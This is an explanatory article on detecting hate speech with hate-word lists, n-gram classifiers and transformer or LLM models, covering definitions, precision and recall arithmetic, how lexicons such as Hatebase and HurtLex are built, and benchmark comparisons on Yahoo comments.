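# Hate-word lists, n-grams and learned models for detecting hate speech

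## What are hate-word lists, n-grams and learned models?

A hate-word list, or lexicon, is a collection of slurs, insults and other terms that its makers take as signs of hate speech. Some lists give each term a weight, so that a severe slur counts for more than a mild insult. The simplest program built on such a list, the lookup rule, flags every message that contains a listed term, whatever else the message says. Other programs learn from examples. People first label some thousands of messages as hateful or not, and an algorithm then finds which features of the text go with which label. The features can be n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words or characters, or patterns that a neural network learns for itself. Both kinds of program exist because social media platforms forbid hate speech and human moderators cannot read everything that users post.

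### Hate speech, offensive language, abusive language

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language is rude or vulgar wording that need not attack any group, and abusive language is the umbrella term for both. *THOS* (2023), which presents a collection of labelled tweets, uses an example to distinguish the first two. Teasing someone about their sunburn after a beach party is not hate speech, but a joke about another person's skin colour can be. Offensive language is a poor guide to hate speech, since around 55% of the THOS tweets that count as hate speech contain none, and much of the offensive language is not hate speech.

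Studies differ on whether hate speech counts as offensive language, so a tally of "offensive" posts may or may not include it. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, treat hate speech as a subset of both offensive and abusive language. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, gave each tweet exactly one of three labels, so a tweet counts as offensive only if it is not hateful.

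The distinction between explicit abuse, which contains an abusive word, and implicit abuse, which does not, matters even more for word lists. "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" is an implicit example from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), and no list of slurs would catch it. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, collected harder cases, including forum posts that used "skypes" as a code word for Jews. A list could include that word, but it would then flag people arranging a video call. Explicit words can mislead too, since members of a targeted group may use a slur among themselves in a friendly or proud sense (a reclaimed slur).

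Sources differ on where offensive speech becomes hate speech. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) gathered 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, and found that they vary in whom they protect, what intent they require and which acts they cover. Some of this variation follows from purpose, since laws define what a court may punish and platform rules define what a moderator should delete. Some comes from borrowing. For example, a Levantine Arabic dataset uses a borrowed definition that covers gender and sexual orientation, which the Syrian, Jordanian and Israeli laws in that comparison leave out. Of the 135 datasets examined in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), 41 used their creators' own definition, 71 borrowed one and 23 reported none.

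Differences in how datasets define hate speech change the labels. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions in four datasets. Dynamic excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Measuring Hate Speech counts malicious language about any innate characteristic, so a tirade against men can be hate speech there but not in Dynamic.

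How well a word list detects hate speech depends heavily on how the labelling guidelines treat slurs. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 guidelines, reprinted in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020), give the use of a sexist or racial slur as their first criterion for hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, told their labellers that no word, however offensive, is enough by itself to make a message hate speech. Flagging messages that contain a listed slur is therefore close to correct by definition under the first guidelines, but often wrong under the second. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues pointed out in a joint paper that some messages count as hate speech under one set of guidelines and only as offensive under the other.

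### What each method does with one message

Take the invented message "Charlie fed the little bird again". It is harmless, yet "charlie" and "bird" both stood on the list, drawn from the crowd-sourced site Hatebase, with which Davidson and colleagues collected their tweets. (Both words have slang senses that refer to people.)

A lookup program lowercases the message, splits it into words and compares each one with the list. "Charlie" matches, so the program flags the message. The second match and the other four words don't affect the result. With a weighted list, the program can instead add up the weights of the matching terms and flag the message only if the sum passes a threshold.

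A trained lexicon is a classifier that uses the same listed words but learns their weights from labelled messages. It turns the message into a row of zeros and ones, one position per listed term, here with a 1 for "charlie" and a 1 for "bird". Logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, adds the weights of the terms present to a constant,

z = b + w(charlie) + w(bird),

and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that training has produced b = −2, w(charlie) = 0.1 and w(bird) = −0.3, because both words mostly turned up in messages that people had labelled harmless. Then z = −2.2, p is about 0.10, and the message passes. A message with a single severe slur of weight 3.5 would get z = 1.5 and p = 0.82. The weakness is that every message whose only listed words are "charlie" and "bird" gets the same 0.10, including the vicious ones.

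An n-gram classifier does the same arithmetic with far more features. The message yields six single words, five pairs ("charlie fed", "little bird") and four triples, and each has its own weight if it occurred in the training data. Many systems also scale the features by TF-IDF, a factor that rises with a term's frequency in the message and falls with the number of messages that contain it, so "the" counts for little. Now "fed" and "little bird" can lower the score. The classifier still ignores word order beyond triples, and an n-gram that never occurred in training contributes nothing. In *Hate speech detection*, MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that this approach omits something important about language but note that it works well on many tasks.

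Character n-grams are sequences of n consecutive characters. "Little" contains the three-character sequences "lit", "itt", "ttl" and "tle", and someone who types "l1ttle" to dodge a filter keeps the last two. A classifier that works with whole words would treat "l1ttle" as an unknown word. Schmidt and Wiegand, in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, see character n-grams as a way to reduce the spelling problem in user-written text. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, tested character-based methods on online comments and beat the earlier state of the art.

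A transformer such as BERT is a neural network that learns from large amounts of general text before it is given any labelled tweets. It represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts every vector based on the others. The vector for "bird" should end up close to those for other animals if "fed" and "little" are nearby, but further from them in a sneering remark about a woman. Developers then fine-tune the network on labelled messages, adjusting it until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Because words with similar meanings have similar vectors, the same message about a sparrow would get much the same score, whereas an n-gram classifier has to learn "sparrow" separately.

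A large language model (LLM), which is a much bigger transformer, can classify text without the labelled messages by following written instructions. Paschalides and colleagues instruct their models to judge the text as a whole and classify it as "hate" or "non-hate". One of the prompts in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, contains definitions of hate, abuse and neutral language, followed by a question about which of them apply to the tweet.

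Pasting a dataset's own definition into a model's instructions doesn't reliably resolve the disagreements over definitions. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on four datasets with seven models that accept written criteria, not including the commercial LLMs. Across the 28 comparisons, the definition significantly raised agreement with the dataset's labels eight times, lowered it eight times and made no clear difference in the other twelve.

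### From hand-written rules to neural networks

*Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) describes an early prototype for detecting "flames", the abusive messages that visitors sent to the operators of political websites. The prototype checked each sentence for 47 handwritten features, such as "you" followed by a noun phrase ("you bozos") or a short command ("get lost"). A decision tree trained on 720 messages then used these features to classify each message. On 460 new messages, it recognised 64% of the flames and 98% of the acceptable messages. A search for obscenities would have done badly, since only 12% of the flames contained any and over a third of the vulgar messages were not flames. Commercial filters still relied mostly on blacklists and text-search patterns in 2016, when *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, by Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, presented a trained alternative.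 By then, researchers usually used n-gram classifiers. Recurrent neural networks, which process a message word by word, came next, and BERT and its variants displaced them from about 2019, as Yin and Zubiaga recount. Researchers still use n-grams. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues trained a classifier on word and character n-grams for comparison. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which worked from instructions alone, at sorting posts from the HateXplain dataset into hateful, offensive and normal.

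### Three jobs for a list

A list can be the whole detector, as in lookup or a trained lexicon, but used this way it usually does worse than a classifier that uses all the words. It can also add a feature, such as the number of listed words in the message, to a model that already uses n-grams or vectors. According to Schmidt and Wiegand, most researchers had used lists either as a baseline or as an added feature.

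The remaining job is to find or count messages, often before any detector exists. Hate speech is rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that it made up an average of 0.7% of tweets in random samples from one day in September 2022, so a team labelling random tweets reads about 140 others for every hateful one. Searching for listed words reduces this work, and Wang and colleagues found that the makers of 73 of the 135 datasets they examined had searched by keyword. Repeating the same search every month can also give a rough measure of how much hate speech a platform carries.

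Davidson and colleagues collected some 25,000 tweets that all contained a Hatebase term, and only 5% were judged hateful by a majority of labellers. Lookup with the same list would flag the entire dataset, so it would find every hateful tweet but be wrong about 95% of what it flagged. Because the search returned only tweets with a listed term, the sample can't show how many hateful tweets it missed.

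### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages are hateful, and that a list flags 300 messages, of which 90 are hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 9,590 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hateful, 90/300 or 30%. Recall is the share of hateful messages that the list flags, 90/200 or 45%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.30 × 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.36. The harmonic mean stays near the lower value. A program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%, so its F1 is 0.04, while the ordinary average would be 0.51. Accuracy is useless here because the list gets 96.8% of the messages right, less than the 98% for a program that never flags anything. If the list were used to count hateful messages,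 it would give 300 instead of the actual 200.

The makers of a list can trade precision for recall, or the reverse. MacAvaney and colleagues observe that a list of only racial slurs would have high precision and low recall, and that adding words that are only sometimes hateful, such as "trash" or "swine", raises recall but causes more false alarms.

Many papers report macro-averaged F1, which is the plain average of the F1 for each class. For the non-hateful class in the example, precision is 9,590/9,700, recall is 9,590/9,800 and F1 is 0.98. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.67, much higher than the hateful class's F1 of 0.36, for the same 300 flags. Paschalides and colleagues calculate that labelling everything non-hateful gives a macro-F1 of 0.431 on Measuring Hate Speech, where about a quarter of the comments are hateful. Averages that weight each class by its size make a detector look even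 better. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which makes an F1 of about 0.51. The overall F1 was high because of the merely offensive tweets, which made up 76% of the data.

Scores from different datasets are not comparable, even on the same measure, because they depend on the share of messages that are hateful. Suppose the list from the example still catches 45% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 2.1% of the rest, but is applied to 10,000 messages of which 2,000 are hateful. It flags 900 hateful messages and about 170 others, so precision rises from 30% to 84% and F1 from 0.36 to 0.59. If only 0.7% of messages were hateful, the share that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, F1 would fall to 0.20. The share also varies widely between published datasets, with hateful messages making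 up 5% of the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and 69% of HateCheck, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to test detectors.

Tonneau and colleagues saw the effect with real models. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls when hate speech is rare, and part because the models mistook offensive tweets for hate speech. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country scored as most hateful were offensive but attacked no group.

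A learned model's performance also depends on its training data. Models can be tested in-domain, on messages from the same source as the training data, or cross-domain, on messages from another source. Paschalides and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, in-domain and got a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82. It scored 0.273 when trained on Measuring Hate Speech and tested on HateCheck. The text source, the labellers and the definition of hate speech all changed in that test, so the drop cannot be attributed to the definition alone.

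## How are hate-word lists made, and what separates a good list from a bad one?

A program that detects hate speech by looking up words is limited by the quality of its list. Researchers use lists made by volunteers, by experts, and by classifiers that sort words the way other classifiers sort messages. Whoever makes a list must choose a test for including words. Including every word that anyone has ever used as a slur produces a far longer list than including only words that most people would take as insults, and much of the difference between good and bad lists comes from this choice.

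### Volunteers

The Sentinel Project, a genocide-prevention group, launched Hatebase, the best-known volunteer list, on 25 March 2013 to help researchers detect the early stages of mass violence. The group's *Hatebase* page describes an interface like Wikipedia's, where users classified terms and recorded "sightings" of them in particular places. In Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013), the founder, Timothy Quinn, called Hatebase a layer of data, like traffic on a city map. For that purpose it doesn't matter much if a word is harmless elsewhere, because the sighting ties the hateful use to a place, but a filter built from the vocabulary alone loses that information.

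Hatebase grew to more than 3,600 terms, according to Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*, and Hatebase's *The Platform* lists coverage of more than 95 languages and 175 countries. Its operators retired it in 2022. According to the notice on Hatebase, they deleted the user data and deprecated the interface that let other programs fetch the terms. People can still look up terms on the archived website, but the list no longer grows.

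Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, is the other big source. Its editors tag meanings as "derogatory", "pejorative" or "vulgar", and a program can collect every word that has such a tag. But each tag applies to one meaning, and a plain list of words loses that distinction. "Snowflake", for example, would be listed because its sense of "an oversensitive person" is tagged, although the word also has an ordinary meaning.

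### Experts

Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues built their list by hand in 2010 for *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification*. They collected about 2,700 words, phrases and expressions and gave each a weight from 1 to 5 for how strongly it suggested an abusive message. They then adjusted the weights over several rounds on labelled messages to separate abusive from acceptable messages as well as possible. A site could use the weights to set its own tolerance. Some entries contained a placeholder, such as "somebody" in "chew somebody's ass out", which could be replaced by up to three words. The program also accepted other verb and noun endings, so the entries matched tens of thousands of word sequences.

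There were only 1,525 labelled messages, 487 of them abusive, which isn't much data for 2,700 weights. Many entries probably never occurred in the training messages, so their weights would have kept the experts' first guess.

Gitari and colleagues (2015) collected verbs that condone or encourage violence, which insult lists leave out. A call to attack a group can use a polite name for the group, so a list of slurs would miss it. Schmidt and Wiegand, who describe both lists in their survey, remark that relatively little is known about how such lists were made.

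HurtLex started from a list of Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had sorted into 17 categories. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti extended it through MultiWordNet and BabelNet, databases that group words by meaning across languages. They then translated it semi-automatically and had experts annotate the result.

### Training a classifier to pick the words

In 2018, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues described the steps for building a list automatically in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*. They start by assuming that abusive words are a subset of negative words. Other negative words, such as "disappointed", are not abusive.

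To get words with reliable labels, the team first drew 500 nouns, 500 verbs and 500 adjectives from the negative entries of the Subjectivity Lexicon, a dictionary of opinion words, and added 150 abusive words that occurred often on other lists. Five native English speakers from a crowdsourcing site judged each of the 1,650 words. To keep out ambiguous words, the team counted a word as abusive only if at least four of the five said it was, and 551 words passed.

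Next, the team gathered clues that could tell the 551 from the other 1,099:

- **A sentence pattern.** They searched for "called me a ...", "called him a ..." and "called her a ...". In a collection of web pages with 2.3 billion words, the most frequent matches included "liar" and "idiot" but also "hero", "horse" and "saint". Two weeks of Twitter gave many more matches and far nastier ones. The team used each noun's frequency rank on Twitter as a feature, and also looked at which adjectives stood in front of these nouns. They found no such pattern for verbs.
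- **Dictionaries.** The classifier received the words of each entry's gloss, the short text that explains the meaning, on the idea that abusive words have similar glosses. It also received usage tags and the broad classes of WordNet, a dictionary database by linguists. Of the words in WordNet's class "person", 76% were abusive.
- **Intensity.** "Filthy" is stronger than "dirty", and 32% of the strong negative words were abusive, against 14% of the weak ones. The team also worked out finer scores from star ratings, since strong words turn up in one-star reviews. Amazon reviews mostly condemn films and gadgets ("horrible"), so they added a site where people also review other people ("loser", "arrogant"). The scores from reviews of people worked slightly better.
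- **Point of view.** "Ugly" expresses the speaker's opinion, while "disappointed" reports how someone in the sentence feels. About 33% of the speaker words were abusive, and only 10% of the others.
- **Word embeddings.** These are vectors that a program learns from the company each word keeps, here in Amazon reviews and web pages.

The team trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on nine tenths of the words, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. They also tried methods that need no judged words. One treated the nouns from the Twitter pattern as abusive and very frequent words as harmless, then spread these labels to words with similar vectors.

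| What the method used to find abusive words | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (calls every word non-abusive) | 0.400 |
| Labelled posts, word counts | 0.622 |
| Labelled posts, word embeddings | 0.658 |
| Twitter pattern, labels spread to similar words | 0.740 |
| Judged words, embeddings only | 0.757 |
| Judged words, all the other clues | 0.775 |
| Judged words, everything combined, including the spread labels | 0.816 |

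The scores for labelled posts matter because large collections of labelled posts already exist, and reading the abusive words off them would be cheaper than asking raters about single words. The team tried it with 115,643 Wikipedia comments. Their simpler version used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word's comments are abusive with how often comments are abusive in general:

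PMI(word) = log( P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) ).

In this collection, 11.6% of comments are abusive. If 58% of the comments containing a word are abusive, which is five times the overall rate, the word would score log 5. A word unrelated to abuse would score log 1, which is 0. The other version used embeddings, so it could also score words that never occur in the comments.

Both versions did badly, even though the team gave them the most favourable cut-off between abusive and harmless words. This is probably because people labelled whole comments, so every word in an abusive comment, including words about its topic, was partly counted as abusive. The support vector machine had an advantage because it learned from words that people had judged. But the method that spread labels from the Twitter pattern reached 0.740 without any judged words.

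To get a longer list, the team used one classifier to find the negative words in Wiktionary's vocabulary, and their best classifier then labeled 2,989 of those as abusive. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since the best classifier had a macro precision of 0.829 on the judged words. The team tested the long list by using it to classify posts from unfamiliar sources, where on average it did better than classifiers trained on the whole text.

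### Noise, and why a longer list can be worse

Hatebase includes "pancake" and "Pepsi" as well as "Charlie". Wiegand and colleagues found entries such as "bag", "Tim" and "yellow" in Razavi and colleagues' list and in Wiktionary's collection of derogatory terms. Presumably each word qualifies because somebody has used it as an insult, but a program that flags these words mostly flags harmless uses.

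A single word with a common harmless meaning can spoil a list. Suppose that a collection contains 200 hateful messages, and that a short list of clear slurs flags 100 messages, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall 40% and its F1 0.53. Then someone adds "yellow", which occurs in 2,000 other messages, 20 of them hateful. Recall rises to 50%, but precision drops to about 5% and F1 to 0.09. The list gets worse because "yellow" is so common in its ordinary sense, which a person who submits a slur to a website has no reason to consider. Unlike a simple lookup, a trained lexicon could learn to give "yellow" less weight.

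Wiegand and colleagues compared several lists by giving a classifier only the frequency of listed words in each post. On all four test collections, their 551 judged words did better on average than two lists about three times as long, the 1,609 single words from Wiktionary and the 1,746 from Razavi and colleagues. On one collection, the lead over the Razavi list was less than one point of F1 (on a scale of 100). Wiegand and colleagues credit their list's performance to the rule of four raters out of five. Hatebase came last, but this is weaker evidence because only 430 of its single words were in the test, and they blame its small size as well as its ambiguous entries.

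Ambiguity is common on the other lists too. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merged nine lists, including Hatebase, HurtLex and Wiktionary's derogatory terms. Merging reduced about 30,000 entries to 21,263, so the lists overlap surprisingly little. Dropping plurals, very short words and anything without a usable Wiktionary entry left 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of those, or 37%, have both an offensive and a neutral meaning in Wiktionary. Some of this ambiguity is deliberate. HurtLex, for example, has categories for animals, plants and occupations, whose names become insults only when applied to a person.

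Papers report different sizes for the same list, so two papers that name the same list may well have used different sets of words. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, put Hatebase at 1,565 entries, while Franzese and colleagues put it at 2,589. Ali and colleagues give 1,650 entries for the list of Wiegand and colleagues, which is the number of words the raters judged, including the 1,099 they rejected. Franzese and colleagues give 8,478 for the same list, almost three times the 2,989 words the classifier chose, so their figure probably includes words it rejected.

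### Missing adjectives

Most of the older lists consist overwhelmingly of nouns. Nouns are the most common abusive words, but Wiegand and colleagues argue that lists also need adjectives such as "vile", "slimy" and "moronic". Their raters judged 45% of the nouns, 34% of the adjectives and 18% of the verbs to be abusive.

Adjectives help a list most when someone disguises the noun. People who replace a letter of an insult with a zero or an asterisk usually leave an adjective such as "slimy" unchanged, perhaps because it seems less offensive. A list that contains "slimy" can therefore catch the message even when it misses the main insult.

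In the judged list, 31% of the abusive words are adjectives. That share says little about English, because the team had picked 500 words of each kind to begin with. The 2,989 words are better evidence, since they come from Wiktionary's whole vocabulary, and about 800 of them, or 27%, are adjectives. (The classifier had learned from the balanced sample, so this isn't fully independent either.)

### Keeping a list up to date

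Lists also go out of date. Wiegand and colleagues mention "remoaner", an insult for people who complain about the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which no list from 2015 could have contained. Users also disguise old words by dropping vowels or putting a full stop in the middle.

Ali and colleagues extend lists by using embeddings to find similar words. They began with six lists of over 16,000 entries in total and removed duplicates, non-English words and words with common harmless uses, which left only 749 words. The cleaning was necessary because each wrong entry could bring in more wrong entries. For example, "India" is in Hatebase, and a program that looks for words similar to "India" would add the names of other countries.

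The next step compares the vector v of each word in a collection of posts with the vector u of each listed word. The measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Any word that scored at least 0.75 became a candidate, and people then checked the candidates by hand and threw out 36% of them. Depending on the type of embedding, the final list had between 1,006 and 1,433 words. Similar vectors only mean that people use two words in similar surroundings, which is why the check by hand matters. A spelling that appears just once or twice also leaves a program like Word2Vec little to learn from, so this works for popular misspellings and less well for improvised ones.

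The longest list gave the best results. With a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, accuracy rose from 0.79 with the 749 original words to 0.85 with the 1,433, and recall for hateful posts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. With a support vector machine, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82, but recall fell from 0.77 to 0.70. These gains probably overstate how well the method would keep a list current, because it searches for new words in the kind of posts it is about to classify. The results don't show that the longer list would work on next year's posts.

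Ali and colleagues have even weaker evidence that old lists fail with time. They ran the 2017 models of Davidson and colleagues on a "newer" dataset, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. But the newer posts date from 2016 and 2017, so slang had hardly any time to change. The labels did change, because Ali and colleagues counted both "hateful" and "abusive" posts in the new data as hate speech. That could easily explain the drop.

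Some of the new words are doubtful too. The team ran their full system, which combines the list with BERT, on 76,378 unlabelled posts and counted "typical sigma behavior" among the hate speech that another tool had missed. "Sigma" is internet slang for a self-reliant loner, and it's hard to see which group the post attacks. The same system missed a post that called someone a xenophobe and a halfwit, because neither word was on the list.

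Other recent work extends vocabularies in narrower ways. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) uses embeddings of words and users that change over time to find 455 new terms from the "manosphere", a group of online communities concerned with men's grievances against women, and scores each term's relevance to each subcommunity. A word can be typical of such a community without being abusive. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal, 2025) added a few dozen slang terms and spelling variants to BERT's own vocabulary so that the model would not break them into meaningless fragments. Accuracy rose by at most 0.6 percentage points, or fewer than 30 of about 5,000 test tweets.

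### Language models as editors

Franzese and colleagues used large language models to prune a list down to words that have gained a hateful sense while keeping a harmless one, such as "snowflake" or "curry". For each of the 2,503 ambiguous words, they gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the dictionary definitions and asked whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not. They hid the word itself so that the model couldn't rely on its existing associations with it. This left 522 words. When the instructions included two worked examples and sample quotations, the same model kept 2,427, so the result depended heavily on the prompt.

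Two stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then each judged the 522 words twice, once as a linguist from the early 20th century and once as a modern one. Words that only one of the two linguists called hateful became candidates. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates on average, and runs of different models about 5%, so the team ran each model ten times, pooled its candidates, and kept the 23 words that both models had produced. They removed four of these by hand, which left 19.

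As a check, the team had picked five words in advance that any good method should find, and all five were among the 23. The check is weaker than it looks, because the instructions for the historical linguist gave one of the five, "snowflake", as an example of an inoffensive word. All 19 words moved from harmless to hateful, which the team attributes to its historical texts, since old newspapers printed few slurs. A list of 19 words is too short to be useful as a filter, and the team doesn't intend it as one. They suggest using it to test whether moderation systems flag harmless posts, such as one about curry.

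### Languages with few resources

Makers of lists for smaller languages often have to borrow words from existing lists. Pamungkas, Purworini and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing hate speech detection in Indonesian using abusive words lexicon*, built lists for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. They used Google Translate to translate the Indonesian version of HurtLex into Javanese and Sundanese, then merged each version with words from earlier research on that language. After removing duplicates and checking the words by hand, they had 577 words for Indonesian, 575 for Javanese and 526 for Sundanese. The older local lists consisted mainly of open swearing, while HurtLex contributed more indirect insults.

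The drawback is that insults from De Mauro's Italian list could be translated into Javanese only through Indonesian, in a partly automatic step followed by a fully automatic one. Insults depend on local custom, so even a correct translation can be a word that no Javanese speaker would use as an insult. Slurs that exist only in Javanese have to come from the local lists.

Newer work includes vocabularies for English, French and Greek in *Explain the Flag* (2026). *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) avoids translation by growing a vocabulary from hand-picked words. The researchers looked up the 50 nearest neighbours of each word among the embeddings, then the 25 nearest neighbours of every word on the longer list, and then the 10 nearest of every word after that. This produced 8,728 words. Without overlap, a single starting word would have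 produced over 12,500, so the searches must have returned many of the same words. The starting words included party names, religious terms and other ordinary vocabulary as well as insults, because the researchers wanted a varied sample of texts for people to label. That mix makes the vocabulary unsuitable as a lookup list.

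## How do word lists on their own compare with n-grams?

N-gram classifiers beat word lists by a wide margin when the training and test messages come from the same source. Most direct comparisons date from 2015 and 2016, before transformers became the usual choice. In the largest, Nobata and colleagues tested both methods on the same Yahoo comments.

### Lists and n-grams on Yahoo comments

Nobata and colleagues used reader comments from two Yahoo sites, Finance and News. According to *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019), 7.0% of the 759,402 Finance comments and 16.4% of the 1,390,774 News comments were abusive. Yahoo employees trained in moderation labeled the comments. "Abusive" covered profanity and derogatory remarks as well as hate speech, so a swear word could be enough for a comment to count as abusive, which should suit a word list.

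For each site, the team trained on 80% of the comments and tested on the other 20%. They used the same regression method throughout and changed only the features, so differences between the trained models come from the features:

- **Word n-grams** were single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Character n-grams** were runs of three to five characters, including spaces.
- **Style counts** included the comment's length, its capital letters, its politeness words and the number of blacklisted words in it.
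- **Grammatical links** connected words that belong together in a sentence even when other words stand between them.
- **Vectors** came in three versions. Two averaged the embeddings of a comment's words, and one represented the comment as a whole.

The team tested the word list both as a plain lookup and as a trained lexicon. They name Hatebase as a source of their blacklists, so the list probably included some of Hatebase's ambiguous entries.

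Nobata and colleagues repeated the test on 951,736 Finance comments, 5.9% of them abusive, that Djuric, Zhou and colleagues had used in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*. This time they split the comments into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Djuric and colleagues called the flagged comments hate speech, which they defined as abuse that targets group characteristics, while Nobata and colleagues called them abusive. According to Mehdad and Tetreault, the labels came from staff, users who reported comments and programs that search for abusive patterns. Those programs probably gave the word list another small advantage, since a list easily finds what a pattern search has already found.

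| Features (F1) | Finance | News | Djuric comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, lookup | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Word list, trained lexicon | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.595 |
| Style counts | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 |
| Word vectors from news text | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| Word vectors from Yahoo comments | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.671 |
| Whole-comment vectors | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.672 |
| Grammatical links | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.651 |
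| Word n-grams | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.741 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 |

On all three collections, character n-grams scored higher than everything except a model that combined all the features. The trained lexicon scored far below the n-grams but beat the vectors from news text on Finance and News.

Lookup did slightly worse on News than on Finance, even though News had more than twice the share of abusive comments, which by itself should have raised F1. So the list must have missed more of the abuse on News or flagged more of the clean comments. The n-gram classifiers did better on News, which Nobata and colleagues think may be due to its larger training set. Lookup isn't trained, so more labelled comments can't help it.

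### Where the gap comes from

Nobata and colleagues published precision and recall for the Djuric comments, 56,280 of which are abusive. The comment counts in the last two columns follow from those figures.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Abusive comments found | Clean comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.519 | 0.557 | 31,300 | 29,100 |
| Trained lexicon | 0.662 | 0.540 | 30,400 | 15,500 |
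| Word n-grams | 0.713 | 0.771 | 43,400 | 17,500 |
| Character n-grams | 0.732 | 0.821 | 46,200 | 16,900 |

Learned weights removed almost half of the false alarms while losing only about 3% of the correct flags. Such weights can distinguish between spellings that a word list containing both would treat alike. The classifier in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (Malmasi and Zampieri, 2018) learned from tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The N-word spelled with "-er" was its second-strongest single-word sign of hate speech, while the spelling with "-a" was among the top twenty signs of merely offensive language.

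But weights can't raise recall. Every comment without a listed word gets the same score, the model's constant, so in practice a trained lexicon can only withdraw some of the flags that lookup would raise. On the Djuric comments, lookup missed 44% of the abuse. Even if perfect weights removed every false alarm, recall would stay at 0.557 and F1 would be 0.715. Word n-grams reached an F1 of 0.741 despite thousands of false alarms, so the list's main weakness was missing vocabulary.

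Word n-grams found 13,000 more abusive comments than the trained lexicon, but also produced about 2,000 more false alarms. Some of the gain must come from insults that were missing from the list. But ordinary words are also associated with abuse. In *Cyber Hate Speech on Twitter*, Burnap and Williams (2015) noticed phrases such as "send them home" and "get them out" in tweets about a terrorist murder, and none of the words in these phrases belongs on a hate-word list.

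Words that aren't on a hate-word list can also be evidence that a message is inoffensive. Malmasi and Zampieri found that "of those", "said it" and "job at" were among the word pairs most typical of inoffensive tweets. "Marriage is" was also on their list, but probably more because of what people were discussing when the tweets were collected than because of how polite they were.

Word pairs capture little grammar. Nobata and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Jews "lower class pigs". The group's name and "pigs" are too far apart for any pair to contain both, so a word n-gram model can weigh each of them but can't connect them. The grammatical links were meant to handle such cases, but on their own they beat word n-grams only on News, and only by 0.008.

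### Characters and misspellings

Character n-grams found 2,800 more abusive comments than word n-grams and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The usual explanation is that they handle misspellings better, deliberate or not. With the spaces around it, "lowlife" contains 18 runs of three to five characters, and nine of them survive if someone writes "l0wlife". One of the nine is "wlife", which occurs in hardly any other English word, so the weight a model learns for it comes almost entirely from "lowlife" and still counts toward the new spelling. Missing spaces do even less damage, since "youlowlife" still contains every run inside the insult.

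Mehdad and Tetreault tested this more directly on the Djuric comments. They used two algorithms, each with n-grams of either one to five words or one to five characters. The first, a support vector machine, received for each n-gram the logarithm of its average count in abusive comments divided by its average count in clean ones. The second trained one neural language model on abusive comments and another on clean comments, then classified each new comment by which model gave it the higher probability.

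| Algorithm | Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Words | 84 | 60 | 70 |
| Support vector machine | Characters | 83 | 72 | 77 |
| Neural language models | Words | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Neural language models | Characters | 60 | 78 | 68 |

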